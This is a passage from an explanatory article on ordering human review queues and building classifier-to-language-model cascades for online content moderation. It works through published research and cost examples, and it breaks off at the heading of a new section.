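A middling Perspective score can also reflect disagreement among readers. In the documentation that ModsysML copied, a comment gets a training label of 0.6 if 6 of 10 raters tagged it as toxic. A model can therefore be correct in predicting 0.5 for a comment that half of its readers find toxic. If such a comment goes to one moderator, another might well have made the opposite decision.

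### What uncertainty adds to a queue

*Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues at Jigsaw and Google Research, 2021) provides much of the basis for comparing the first two orders. It distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. Data uncertainty comes from the labels, as when raters understand a comment or the guidelines differently, and more training data will not remove it. Model uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, such as a new slang word or a deliberate misspelling, and more data can reduce it.

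To capture both, several of their methods average the predictions of different versions of the same model. One trains ten models in parallel. Another runs one model ten times with random parts of the network switched off. The resulting average probability *p* gives an uncertainty score of

*p*(1 − *p*),

which is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*. It is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5, 0.09 at 0.1 or 0.9, and zero at either end. Sorting by it gives the same order as sorting by distance from 0.5.

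They then needed a measure of what the reviewers contribute. *Review efficiency* is the share of reviewed comments that the model would have got wrong. If reviewers read a fraction *α* of all comments and never err, the accuracy of the whole system is

model accuracy + *α* × review efficiency.

The second term is the share of all comments on which a reviewer replaces a wrong decision with a right one. On the example platform, deleting posts that score 0.80 or higher without review produces 10,240 errors a day, an accuracy of 98.98%. Reviewing the 10,000 posts between 0.80 and 0.99 has an efficiency of 30% and covers 1% of traffic, so accuracy rises by 0.30 percentage points to 99.28%. Review efficiency is limited because reviewers cannot correct more errors than the model makes. If a model is wrong on 4% of comments and people read 10% of them, efficiency cannot exceed 40%, however the comments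 are chosen.

Kivlichan and colleagues trained their models on about 200,000 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles, and tested the models on comments from about 50 English-language news sites. (The paper mentions one million news comments, but its count of toxic ones is out of nearly two million.) About 9.6% of the Wikipedia comments were toxic, compared with 2.5% of the news comments. They deliberately used a different setting for testing because a platform's classifier usually has to handle topics and phrases that were not in its training data.

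The models were much worse at telling toxic comments from harmless ones after the move. Their AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, fell from about 0.97 to 0.78, where random scoring would give 0.5. The basic model's accuracy rose from about 92% to 96%, but approving every news comment would have been about 97.5% accurate.

In this setting, sending reviewers the most uncertain comments instead of the most toxic-looking ones raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. On the Wikipedia data, changing the order of review improved the combined AUROC more than any change of model did, at every review fraction tested from 0.1% to 20%. The whole system improved much less, by about 0.01 in AUROC and 0.05 in a measure that averages precision over all levels of recall. A small gain is unavoidable when people read only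 a small part of the traffic.

Much of the gain comes from the arrangement in the last column of the table, where the model's decision stands for every comment that nobody reviews. Under this arrangement, reviewing the most toxic-looking comments mostly confirms removals that the model would have got right. The comparison changes if a platform requires a moderator to approve every removal. Kivlichan and colleagues suggest that such a platform could try reviewing a mixture of very toxic-looking and very uncertain comments.

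The uncertainty order also loses its advantage in review efficiency when reviewers can read more. At high review fractions the toxicity order overtook it, and this happened earlier on the news comments. By then, reviewers working down from the top have got past the obvious abuse and reached the many harmless comments that the model had flagged, while those working outwards from 0.5 have used up the most doubtful cases and are reading comments the model is increasingly sure about. Toxic comments are rarer on the news sites, so the obvious abuse runs out sooner. Even past the crossover, the toxicity order gave a lower combined AUROC, which covers all thresholds, whereas review efficiency measures errors at only one.

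All these figures come from simulations in which the human moderator always gives the right label. Real reviewers sometimes overturn a correct decision. Suppose they are right 90% of the time, whatever the model decided. At a review efficiency of 30%, 100 reviews correct 27 errors and introduce 7 new ones, a net gain of 20. At an efficiency of 10%, they correct 9 and introduce 9, so there is no net gain. People probably also err most often on the posts the model is least certain about, so the real gain from reviewing those posts first is likely to be smaller than the simulated one, though there may still be some gain.

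Ordering posts by uncertainty also puts the model's most confident mistakes last, as Kivlichan and colleagues acknowledge. A model that relies on particular words can be confidently wrong about reclaimed slurs and counterspeech. If a classifier gives the newspaper's match comment a score of 0.995, the comment goes to the back of the uncertainty queue. A reviewer who starts with the highest scores would see it.

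### The most doubtful post is not always at 0.5

A review queue should centre on a probability of 0.5 only if both errors are equally bad. In the running example, posts with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60 have the same uncertainty score, 0.24. But a review saves 4 on the first and 6 on the second, because a wrong removal is the worse error here and the second post is closer to the point where the platform would delete. Ranking posts by the smaller of *pM* and (1 − *p*)*F* accounts for this difference and uses only information the cost rule already needs.

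It matters even more that *p* is a calibrated probability. If a team puts raw scores into *p*(1 − *p*), its reviewers will start with posts that have a raw score of 0.5, only about 15% of which violate the rules on the example platform. Posts with an even chance of violating the rules have a raw score of about 0.82, and those where a review saves most have a raw score of about 0.90. Ordering by highest score avoids this problem because Platt scaling doesn't change the order of the scores.

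This cost-based order is hard to improve on when the queue is large, its scores are calibrated, and its posts belong to one category and have similar audiences, but few platforms have such a queue. A threat is more urgent than a mild insult with the same score, and an insult with a million readers is more urgent than one with ten.

### Expected harm, and Meta's single queue

Since a high score does not mean great harm, a platform that wants to rank by harm must bring in severity and reach separately.

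In *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022), Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gave a detailed account of how it did this. In December 2021, about 15,000 reviewers judged over 2 million pieces of content a day, or about 130 each. That is far fewer than the 500 assumed for the example's text posts, though Meta's reviewers also had images and videos to judge. Software removed the content it classified as unambiguous. The system ranked the rest, which stayed up until a reviewer reached it.

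Meta measured the value of removing a violating post as

(predicted future views + a constant) × severity.

Adding a constant to the expected views keeps serious violations with small audiences from ranking too low. In an invented example, a probable threat in a small group has a probability of 0.6, a severity of 10 and 40 expected views, while an insult under a popular video has a probability of 0.9, a severity of 1 and 5,000 expected views. Multiplying the three numbers gives 240 for the threat and 4,500 for the insult. Adding 1,000 to the views before multiplying raises the scores to 6,240 and 5,400, so reviewers see the threat first.

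Predicted views come from how similar posts by similar users have spread. Severity is harder to estimate because Meta had many risk models, built by different teams for different violations. Some were trained on reviewers' past decisions, and others were simple rules that looked for phrases, so a score of 0.7 could mean quite different things depending on the model. Meta had first given each type of violation a fixed share of reviewers, but these shares could not adjust to sudden changes in what people posted. It then moved to one general model, which was better overall but less precise on particular violations than the specialised models.

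The newer system uses all the models and puts their scores on a common scale. It divides each model's scores into ranges and compares each range with the severity that reviewers later recorded. Permitted posts count as zero, so the predicted severity already includes the probability of a violation. Each post takes the highest of its rescaled scores. If a general hate model scores a post at 0.9 but is usually wrong at that level, and a threat model scores it at 0.6 and is usually right, the threat model determines the post's place in the queue. Engineers can see which model determined that place.

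Meta learns how severe a post was only if somebody reviews it, so a model that started with a low rank would never get its posts reviewed and could never move up. Problems in which one learns only about the options one tries are called *bandit* problems, after slot machines. Meta therefore ranks each model by an optimistic estimate, the predicted severity plus a margin that shrinks as reviews accumulate. A new model gets some reviews at first and continues to get them only if reviewers find violations.

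The estimates change every five minutes and give less weight to older reviews. After the 2021 European football championship final, for example, racist comments about Black players used emojis that were harmless elsewhere. Meta quickly added a rule to detect those emojis alongside talk of football. The ranking could soon reflect how reliable the rule was, and demote it when the abuse declined.

Within the queue, Meta prioritizes content for which the value of review is changing fastest. If a post is spreading now, every minute of delay adds views that removal could have prevented, whereas a post that will get its views gradually over a month can wait until the next day with few extra views.

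In an August 2021 test covering about 2.1 million reviews, the new ranking increased the total value by 13% over the general model, with the same review capacity. Matching that with the general model would have taken about 780,000 more hours of review a year, roughly 390 full-time jobs. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9% to 25.2%, so the true gain could be close to zero. The measure is Meta's own, and it counts only the removal of violating content, not the restoration of permitted posts. That makes sense for a queue of posts that stay up by default, but a platform that hides posts while they wait would also need to count the harm to the people who wrote them.

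Small platforms can use a simpler version of this method. Once a week, a team could compare each classifier's scores with reviewers' decisions to find how often posts with a given score violate the rules. It could then rank posts by multiplying that rate by a severity for each category and a forecast of views. The forecast can start as a rough estimate, such as the author's usual audience.

### What users report

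User reports are the oldest way of filling a review queue. According to Perspective API's *Case Studies*, before automated scoring, publishers could either hire moderators to read every comment before publication or ask users to flag bad ones, and neither allowed moderation in real time. A report comes only after at least one person has read the post.

Reports remain necessary because they do not depend on the classifier. On the example platform, 2,120 violating posts a day score below 0.30, mixed in with over 950,000 others. Sorting by score or by uncertainty will almost never bring one of them to a reviewer. The target of a veiled threat, however, may understand it and report it even if the classifier gives it a low score.

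Ranking posts by number of reports favours popular posts, which collect more reports whether or not they break a rule, and lets organised groups push an innocent author's posts to the top. It is safer to treat a report as evidence that changes the probability that a post breaks a rule. Suppose that users of the example platform are 50 times as likely to report a violating post as a permitted one. A post scoring below 0.30 starts with odds of about 1 to 450 of being a violation. A single report raises the odds to 50 to 450, a probability of 10%, which is just enough for the cost rule to favour a review. A platform can estimate this factor from past reports, with separate estimates for users whose reports have usually been right and users whose reports have usually been wrong. Ten reports from one coordinated group should not count as ten independent pieces of evidence.

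Reported posts then join the same queue as other posts, ranked by expected saving. A team may still want to reserve some review capacity for certain reports, such as those from people who say they are the target of a threat, because estimates based on past traffic won't be very accurate for these.

### When the queue grows faster than people can read

So far we have assumed that the number of posts and reviewers is the same every day. Suppose 10,000 posts enter the queue each day and 20 reviewers judge 500 each, which is just enough to keep up. If an election or a football final raises arrivals by 30%, to 13,000 a day, keeping up would take 26 reviewers. With 20, the backlog grows by 3,000 posts a day. After five days 15,000 posts are waiting, which is a day and a half of work for the 20 reviewers.

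When the surge ends, the backlog remains because the 20 reviewers need their whole day for the 10,000 new posts. Two extra reviewers would take 15 days to clear it. If the team reviews posts in order of arrival, every post in the meantime waits a day and a half. By then most of its readers may already have seen it, so the reviewers prevent much less harm with the same amount of work.

A team sized for the average load will have trouble even without a surge, because reviewers with free time on a quiet morning cannot use it to review posts that arrive on a busy evening. With 23 reviewers, the platform would use about 87% of its review capacity on a normal day and could clear the same backlog in ten days.

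The other remedy is to admit fewer posts when the queue is long. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies how to do this. *Learning to defer* is the branch of machine learning in which a model learns when to decide a case and when to pass it to a person. Much of the work in this branch assigns a fixed penalty to each case passed on, as Chow's rule does to each rejection, and assumes that the person answers at once. Lykouris and Weng instead model the reviewers as having a queue, so the penalty for sending them one more post is the harm caused by making the other posts wait.

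In their model, fixed thresholds put too many posts in the review band on busy days, so reviewers reach them late. On quiet days the band contains too few posts, and reviewers sit idle when they could be catching the classifier's mistakes just outside it.

Their algorithm, called BACID, makes three decisions. It first keeps or removes each new post provisionally, whichever is better on average for posts of its type, where a type is everything the classifier can tell about the post. Next it decides whether to send the post to review. The expected loss per period from leaving the provisional decision in place is *r*, which is the smaller of the expected harm from keeping the post and the expected loss from removing it. This is the same quantity as the saving from a review in the cost rule. If people will go on viewing the post for *ℓ* periods, the total at stake is *rℓ*. The algorithm admits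 the post to the queue if

*β* × *r* × *ℓ* ≥ the number of posts of the same type already waiting,

where *β* sets how much a longer queue counts. Finally, whenever a reviewer is free, the algorithm picks the type with the most posts waiting, adjusted for how quickly people can review it, and takes the oldest post of that type.

For posts with lifetimes of 100 periods, the paper's choice of *β* is about 0.07. If a review saves 6 per period on one type of these posts and 1.67 on another, the algorithm admits posts of the first type while no more than 42 of them are waiting, and posts of the second while no more than 11 are. When staffing drops, the second type reaches its limit sooner, and the classifier alone decides most of its posts. When reviewers catch up, the algorithm admits them again. It makes both adjustments without anyone having to notice the backlog or change a threshold.

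Lykouris and Weng compare the methods by regret, the average loss per period beyond that of an idealised benchmark with the same limited review capacity. They prove that, in the worst case, regret grows in proportion to the longest lifetime, meaning the longest that any post stays relevant, whether the classifier decides everything or every post goes to a person. A fixed band that leaves out some posts can do as badly as having no reviewers, because all the arriving posts might fall outside it. BACID's regret grows only with the square root of the longest lifetime, and no deterministic policy in a broad class can improve on that rate. It is unlikely that every post on a real platform would miss the band, so the proof is better evidence for BACID than against a fixed band.

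Their simulation is closer to ordinary conditions. Over 500,000 periods, staffing repeatedly dropped from nine reviewers to two, and was at two for a fifth of the time. BACID stayed close to the benchmark, while the alternatives did much worse. One alternative was given the arrival rates and staffing for every period in advance but did not use the actual length of the queue. This suggests that tracking the queue is more useful than a good staffing forecast, though the posts were synthetic and of only two types, so the size of the advantage may not carry over.

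The paper also finds a weakness in the optimistic estimates that Meta uses. A platform might have text posts that are harmful half the time and videos, none of them reviewed yet, that are harmful 95% of the time. It is less certain whether a given text post is harmful, and text posts stay relevant for longer, so they always have the longer queue and reviewers never get to a video. With no labels for videos, the algorithm keeps treating them as harmless. The optimistic estimates get a video into the queue, but they don't account for how much its label would help the classifier judge later videos. Lykouris and Weng solve this by reserving one priority place for a post of a type that the classifier cannot yet judge.

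Like Kivlichan and colleagues, they assume that reviewers are always right. They also assume that the platform knows how long each post will stay relevant and that a post does the same harm in every period. In practice, harm usually comes early, so delay does even more damage than in their model. A platform that cannot implement the algorithm can get part of the benefit from a simple rule that raises the bottom of the review band when the wait exceeds a set limit and lowers it when reviewers run short of work.

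### Can language models tell when they need help?

Ordering posts by uncertainty requires a measure of the model's confidence. For a language model, this can be the probability it assigns to its answer or a confidence level included in its output.

The overconfidence that Hu and Liu and colleagues measured may matter less for a review queue, which uses confidence only to put posts in order. A model that reports 99.9% confidence when it is right and 97% when it is wrong is badly overconfident but would still order a queue perfectly. Conversely, a model that reports 95% for every post and is right on 95% of them is perfectly calibrated but useless for ordering. Kivlichan and colleagues ran into the same problem with the Brier score, a standard calibration measure, which did not track how well the model and moderators performed together.

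This affects which corrections are worth making. Temperature scaling does not change which posts are closest to 0.5, so the order by *p*(1 − *p*) stays the same. To change the order, a correction has to move the midpoint, as contextual calibration can. This method measures the model's bias towards one answer when it is given an empty text, then corrects later answers for that bias. Liu and colleagues, who used a single space as the empty text, found that contextual calibration improved calibration more than the other methods for most guard models when they judged users' prompts. Temperature scaling worked better for chatbots' responses. Neither result shows that reviewers would catch more errors by following the corrected order.

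Confidence stated in words ranks posts less precisely. If gpt-oss-safeguard marks 30,000 of the day's 40,000 doubtful posts as "high" confidence, reviewers can't use the label to decide which of the 30,000 to read first. Bachar and colleagues at Zefr instead built separate predictors of whether the language model's decision is correct.

A platform can test a confidence score, whatever its source, by measuring review efficiency, the share of reviewed posts on which the model was wrong. Suppose moderators label 1,000 posts drawn at random from the review band, without seeing the model's verdicts, and find that the model was wrong on 60. If 30 of those errors are among the 100 posts with the lowest confidence, reviewing those 100 has an efficiency of 30%, against 6% for posts picked at random. The model's confidence is then good enough to choose which posts to review when moderators can't review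 them all. However, the other 30 errors are among the 900 posts with higher confidence, which a queue sorted this way would leave until last.

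## Building a cascade

A language model can process the 40,000 doubtful posts before any moderator reads them. In this version of the example platform, the small classifier still deletes posts scoring 0.99 or more and publishes those below 0.30. The language model applies the platform's written rules to the rest, decides 90% of them and sends the other 10% to moderators. The table uses invented prices of $0.001 per model call and $0.10 per human review, and leaves out the small classifier's running cost.

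| Stage | Posts received per day | Settled | Passed on | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 1,000,000 | 960,000 | 40,000 | not counted |
| Language model | 40,000 | 36,000 | 4,000 | $40 |
| People | 4,000 | 4,000 | none | $400 |

The total is $440 a day, against $4,000 for having people review all 40,000, and the platform needs eight reviewers instead of 80. (At these prices a reviewer who judges 500 posts brings in only $50 a day. Realistic pay would make the saving larger.)

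The $3,560 saving has to cover the cost of the model's mistakes on 36,000 posts that the classifier found hard and no person sees. At $0.10 per review, the error costs used so far come to $2 for a wrong removal and $1 for a missed violation. About 1,780 wrong removals or 3,560 missed violations would therefore use up the saving. That is an error rate of about 5% if every mistake is a wrong removal, or 10% if every mistake is a missed violation.

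### Exact matches and blocklists

The check that needs the least computation runs before the classifier and compares each post with texts the platform has already judged. Once a moderator has removed a scam message, the platform can store a fingerprint of it and delete every later copy within milliseconds. Spammers vary their copies, so it helps to standardise the text first. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) did this in *To Jev or Not?* to find near-identical texts in four hate-speech datasets, ignoring differences in Unicode encoding, letter case and spacing.

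Looser matching is risky. In one of those datasets, annotators made tiny changes to a text, such as swapping the group it mentions or negating a phrase, so that a hateful text became harmless or the reverse. A system that deletes anything similar to a known violation would get many of these pairs wrong.

Lists of forbidden words are riskier still. *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (2025) proposes putting a layer of keywords and text patterns in front of a small classifier and blocking every match outright. That layer would delete the comment about the goalkeeper for quoting a slur, before any model had processed it. It is safer to delete a post automatically if it matches a list of whole texts, but send it to a later stage if it only matches a list of words. OpenAI describes a similar arrangement with Osprey, ROOST's open-source rules engine, in which rules act on the clear cases and call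 gpt-oss-safeguard only for ambiguous ones.

The proposed keyword layer is also expected to keep a substantial part of the traffic from reaching the classifier. That seems doubtful on an ordinary platform, because a blocklist handles only the posts it matches. If 98% of posts break no rule, nearly all of them still go on to the classifier.

### The small classifier

The classifier must be fast because every post that passes the lists has to wait for it. Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *GLiNER Guard*, timed their own model of 147 million parameters at 0.02 seconds per text on one A100 graphics processor. WildGuard, with 7 billion parameters, took 0.74 seconds. The example platform receives about 12 posts a second on average. One processor running the small model could keep up, even handling texts one at a time, whereas WildGuard would need nine. One processor would be enough for WildGuard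 if it handled only the 40,000 doubtful posts.

The classifier has to catch as many violations as it can, even if it also raises many false alarms. A false alarm costs only a tenth of a cent because the language model can correct it, while a violation that the classifier lets through costs a thousand times as much in the example.

### The language model as a policy reader

A conventional classifier learns the policy only from labelled examples, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, so it must be retrained when the policy changes. A language model receives the written policy with each post, so the policy team can change a rule and have it applied the same day.

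The policy has to be written for this use. OpenAI recommends four parts: instructions on how to answer, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and four to six short borderline examples. Words such as "generally" and "usually" cause false alarms, and the policy should state which rule takes precedence when two conflict. Early testing suggested a length of 400 to 600 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the model can handle about 10,000. The newspaper's hate policy might define what counts as a slur, permit quoting and reporting abuse, and include an example like the match comment.

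A platform's whole rulebook will not fit in 600 tokens, and adding policies to one prompt lowers accuracy. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model labelled 46.3% of test texts correctly under every policy in the prompt, the smaller one 43.6%, and OpenAI's internal model, Safety Reasoner, 52.2%. This measure is strict because a single wrong label makes the whole text count as a failure. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with unrelated errors, would score 47%. Still, a platform that deletes posts based on these labels should probably make a separate call for each policy. Even five calls per post would cost the example platform only $200 a day.

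The smaller model has done respectably in outside tests. Minko and colleagues measured an average F1 of 83.3% on three benchmarks of chatbot prompts and replies. (F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are.) YuFeng-XGuard, a model less than half its size, scored 86.4%. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. For a common offence with plenty of labels, a larger trained classifier may be the better second stage. A model that works from a written policy is most useful where the rules are new or labels are few.

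It is less certain whether the models follow the definitions they are given. Paschalides and colleagues ran hate-speech models with and without each dataset's own definition. Adding the definition changed up to 28% of a model's predictions, but agreement with the human labels improved significantly in only 29% of comparisons and worsened significantly in another 29%. Splitting the definition into separate questions, such as whether the text targets a group and whether it is abusive, helped in 20% of comparisons and hurt in about 37%.

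In the same study, OpenAI's commercial model GPT-6 Sol scored 0.976 on HateCheck, a set of constructed test sentences that includes counterspeech and reclaimed slurs. (The score is F1 averaged over the hateful and harmless classes.) Older models confused use with mention on comments like the one about the goalkeeper, but this error seems to be much rarer now, at least in clean examples. On real comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, the same model scored 0.682. Some of that shortfall may come from the labels, which reflect the opinions of two or three annotators rather than a careful reading of the definition, but a platform still cannot assume the model will score 0.976 on its own queue.

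The language model also needs a rule for which posts to pass on. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the model returns a label, a probability and its reasoning, and the platform chooses a probability threshold on held-out data. It helps to record why each post was passed on. Bachar and colleagues distinguish missing evidence, such as an absent transcript, from gaps in the policy, such as an edge case that the guidelines do not cover. A moderator can resolve missing evidence by opening the thread, but moderators will keep receiving posts that fall into a policy gap until somebody amends the rules.

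Reasoning takes from under a second to many seconds per post. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously, so that users see the content immediately and the system intervenes afterwards if necessary. A forum could do the same with its doubtful posts, but some violations would stay up for a few seconds.

### What reaches people

The 4,000 posts at the end of the cascade account for $400 of the $440, so the share that the language model passes on matters far more than the price of a call. The daily cost would rise to $840 if the model settled 80% instead of 90%, but only to $600 if calls became five times as expensive. Because moderators no longer see the easy cases, most of their decisions are hard, and 500 a day may be too many.

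Independent work suggests that this stage will remain the bottleneck for hate speech. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested automated detection, including GPT-5.1, on tweets in several languages and found that full automation would either remove large amounts of permitted content or miss a substantial share of the hate. Of the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores, 38% on average were offensive but not hateful. In the paper's simulation of a pipeline with human reviewers, about 1,000 moderators could prevent most exposure to hateful tweets in German, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many for a comparable effect.

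### Violations that the first stage clears

Each day, 2,120 violating posts score below 0.30. They never reach the language model, and they reach a moderator only if a user complains. The cascade's recall therefore can't exceed 89.4%, even if every later stage is perfect.

A second model that reviews only what the first detector flags can remove false alarms, but it can't catch what the detector missed. *PGuard* (2026), by researchers at Alibaba, describes a system of this kind that checks a chatbot's replies as they are being written. Adding a second, reasoning model raised the average score on a set of risky replies from 95.16 to 96.72. All of the gain came from precision, because "recall is capped by the first tier". On ordinary requests, the detector flagged 0.215% of replies, and the second model reduced the share blocked to 0.056%. These are the developer's own figures.

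The ceiling drops when the rules change. If the platform bans jokes about a player's injury, the language model can enforce the new rule the same day, but the small classifier, trained on labels made under the old rules, will give most such jokes a low score and not pass them on. Until the platform retrains the classifier, it needs another way to get these jokes to the second stage, perhaps a word list that sends on every comment mentioning the player.

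If the language model read every post, the 954,000 below 0.30 would cost $954 a day. Suppose it caught 60% of the violations among them and people checked every flag. The 1,272 violations caught would be worth $1,272 at the prices above. If the model also flagged 1% of the permitted posts, moderators would have 9,519 false alarms to read, and the total bill would be about $2,030. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the bill would fall to about $1,180, and the plan would just pay for itself.

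Jev, from the company TypeSafe, is one of a new class of cheaper models called *decision models*, which read written criteria but return only probabilities over a fixed set of answers. On HateCheck it came within 1.6 points of the best commercial language model at about 97% lower cost, according to Paschalides and colleagues. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives its price as $0.042 per million input tokens. At 700 tokens for the policy and the post together, reading all million posts would cost about $29 a day. A platform starting now could use such a model as its first stage, and false alarms would then limit recall more than computing costs would.

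Early deletions are also final unless the author appeals, and the classifier wrongly deletes 120 permitted posts a day. Sending all 6,000 top-scoring posts through the language model would cost $6. If it disagreed with half of the wrong deletions and 1% of the correct ones, people would check about 119 more posts, at a cost of $12, and restore 60 posts whose loss the platform values at $120 in total. This would restore comments like the one about the goalkeeper, which scored 0.995 because of its vocabulary.

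### Why the stages' error rates cannot be multiplied

The example's language model receives 28,000 permitted posts a day, all of which have already misled the classifier. They are full of quoted threats, slurs between friends and angry football talk, and the same features may well mislead the language model. Its error rate on them could therefore be higher than in a test on randomly chosen permitted posts. If it wrongly judged 1% of the posts in such a test to break the rules, that rate would predict 280 wrong removals a day. If it is wrong on 10% of the posts it actually receives, the platform removes 2,800 permitted posts a day. At $2 per wrong removal, that harm exceeds the cost of having people read all 40,000 posts.

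The effect of shared mistakes depends on how the stages are connected. In a cascade, the language model sees only the violations that the classifier flagged. It probably catches more of these than of violations in general, so multiplying the two recalls would underestimate the combined recall. If a platform instead runs both models on every post, and a violation escapes only when both miss it, assuming independent errors would overestimate the combined recall. Two models that each miss 10% of violations would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but up to 10% if they miss the same posts.

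Stages can make the same mistakes because they were trained on the same labels. If annotators marked every comment containing a slur as hateful, a classifier and a language model fine-tuned on their labels will both learn to do this, and a test set labelled by the same people won't reveal the mistake. The first stage can also inherit mistakes from the second, because many teams now use the second stage's large model to label training data for the first stage's small one.

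Rao and Callison-Burch measured how far such mistakes overlap, though in a different task, grading essays, dialogues and chatbot answers against written criteria. They compared 84 of Jev's most confident errors with the verdicts of three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. In 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), the language model gave the same wrong answer, whereas independent errors would have produced about 50%. More expensive models from the same companies did hardly better. The human graders had also disagreed on most of these items, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. Even so, the result is evidence against relying on a second model to catch the first one's confident errors. In a cascade, moreover, the first stage never passes those errors on to the second.

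Adding a model stage mainly saves money. In the same study, cascades from Jev to a language model often cost less than half as much as the best language model alone, but they beat the best single model by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar overlap across 2,485 pairs of models. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and more often if they were accurate or came from the same company. In moderation, two models that are both wrong about a yes-or-no question necessarily agree, so that figure does not carry over directly. A platform needs to know how often the second stage is wrong on the posts that the first got wrong, which it can measure on its own labelled sample.

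Changing vendors may therefore help less than hoped. It seems more promising to provide the later stage with information that the earlier one lacked. If the classifier receives only the match comment, and the language model receives the comment together with the match report it was posted under, the two should be less likely to make the same mistake.

### Cascades in industry

*Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) is one of the first published accounts of a large cascade with language models. The Google team searched 400 million advertising images, collected over 30 days, for sexual content. They selected images similar to known violations, images from accounts with a record of violations, and some images that older models had scored highly. They then removed duplicates and inactive images and sampled from clusters of similar ones, which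 left about 400,000 images, or 0.1%, for the language model. The system copied each verdict to near-duplicates, which doubled the number of images labelled as violations.

Google reports that the pipeline found about twice as many violations as an older model, with better precision, and helped to remove more than 15% of views of violating image ads under that policy. The design saves a great deal of computing, but it searches for violations near those already found. The labels also feed back into the next round of selection, so an advertiser with a new account and a new kind of image could stay outside the search for some time. Copying a verdict to near-duplicates also copies any mistakes, and it is poorly suited to text, where changing one word can reverse the meaning.

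*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes TikTok's system for video, which takes far more computing to process than text. A light first stage compares each new video with a bank of known risky ones and screens out 97.5% of the traffic. A model that handles images and text judges the rest. The system uses 1.5% of the computing needed to run that model on everything. In a live experiment covering 12 kinds of violation, the volume of automatic actions rose by 41% on average, and precision rose by 19%. These figures imply that the system removed more real violations than its predecessor.

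TikTok's offline test could not measure what share of all violations the cascade found, because all 50,000 test videos came from the output of the first stage, and none from the 97.5% that the filter had dropped. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may miss some violations. *UNIVID* (2026) describes another video system, which adds a model to catch violations that the main enforcement model misses. The added model is prompted with similar cases from a bank of about 100,000 that moderators had labelled. Such a model can raise recall beyond the first filter's limit only if it also receives some of what that filter dropped.

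In OpenAI's cascade, which handles text among other content, small classifiers decide only whether content belongs to an area such as biology or self-harm. They pass what they select to Safety Reasoner, which makes the harder judgement of whether it is harmful. This division is sensible for forums too, because a classifier that only has to recognise talk about suicide is less likely to miss a veiled case than one that has to judge its intent. The second stage can take a lot of computing power, up to 16% of the total in some recent launches, according to OpenAI. Those launches began with strict policies, which the company relaxed as it learned about the risks.

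All of these figures come from the companies that built the systems. The 2026 text cascade of Minko and colleagues is also a developer's own work. Their small model passes uncertain cases to a stronger one because it lagged well behind larger models on chatbot replies and on languages other than English. Outside researchers can rarely test a platform's cascade, since they do not see the posts its first stage cleared.

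### Tuning the stages together

The lower threshold should drop below 0.30 when a language model, rather than a person, first reads the posts above it. Passing a post on then takes 0.01 of a review for the model call, plus a 10% chance of a full review, or 0.11 reviews on average. A missed violation counts as 10 reviews, so passing a post on is worthwhile from a probability of about 1.1%, instead of 10%. On the fitted curve, the corresponding raw score falls from 0.39 to about 0.07. Wrong removals by the language model raise it again. If the model deletes 0.5% of the permitted posts it receives, the break-even probability is about 2.1%, and the raw score about 0.12. A team that tuned the classifier first and added the language model later would have kept the old threshold and the old recall ceiling.

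The practical way to tune a cascade is to run every stage on every post in a labelled sample, including posts that an earlier stage would have settled. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) does this for a cascade that grades schoolwork. A small and a large model both score all 2,100 items. The researchers then use those scores to simulate every confidence threshold from 0.01 to 0.99, without further model calls. They discard any threshold that is both more expensive and less accurate than another. From the rest, they choose the cheapest one that keeps chance-corrected agreement with human graders within 0.02 of the large model's.

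A moderation team can use the same table of scores to minimise a different target, the total cost of model calls, reviews and errors. With three thresholds and 20 candidate values for each, a computer can compare all 8,000 combinations in moments. The choice may overfit if the sample has only a few dozen violations, because the best combination will have done well partly by chance. The team should therefore confirm it on labels it has not used. For longer cascades, *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) fits a statistical model of how one stage's confidence depends on another's, which avoids the mistake of multiplying error rates as if the stages were independent. It then searches for the thresholds that minimise errors plus the cost times a chosen weight.

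### Testing each stage alone

The same sample can be used to measure what each stage contributes. The important measure for the classifier is the share of violations it clears. For the language model, it is the error rate on posts that would reach it, which can be far higher than its error rate on random posts. Rerunning the simulation without a stage and comparing the total costs shows whether that stage is worth keeping.

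Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a cascade works, just as it is for a single classifier. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026), whose title refers to chains of reposts, used two models in turn to find hateful posts on the social network Bluesky. GPT-4o-mini screened 2,000 popular posts, and GPT-4o rechecked the ones it flagged. The researchers tested GPT-4o on 133 posts they had labelled by hand, including 100 that GPT-4o-mini had cleared. GPT-4o was 97.7% accurate, but it found only one of the three hateful posts. Approving all 133 posts would have been just as accurate. The researchers concluded that manual inspection had to be a regular part of the pipeline.

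A sample of 100 cleared posts is also too small for most platforms. On the example platform, 100 posts scoring below 0.30 would usually contain no violations, even if the classifier was missing 2,000 a day.

### When a stage is down

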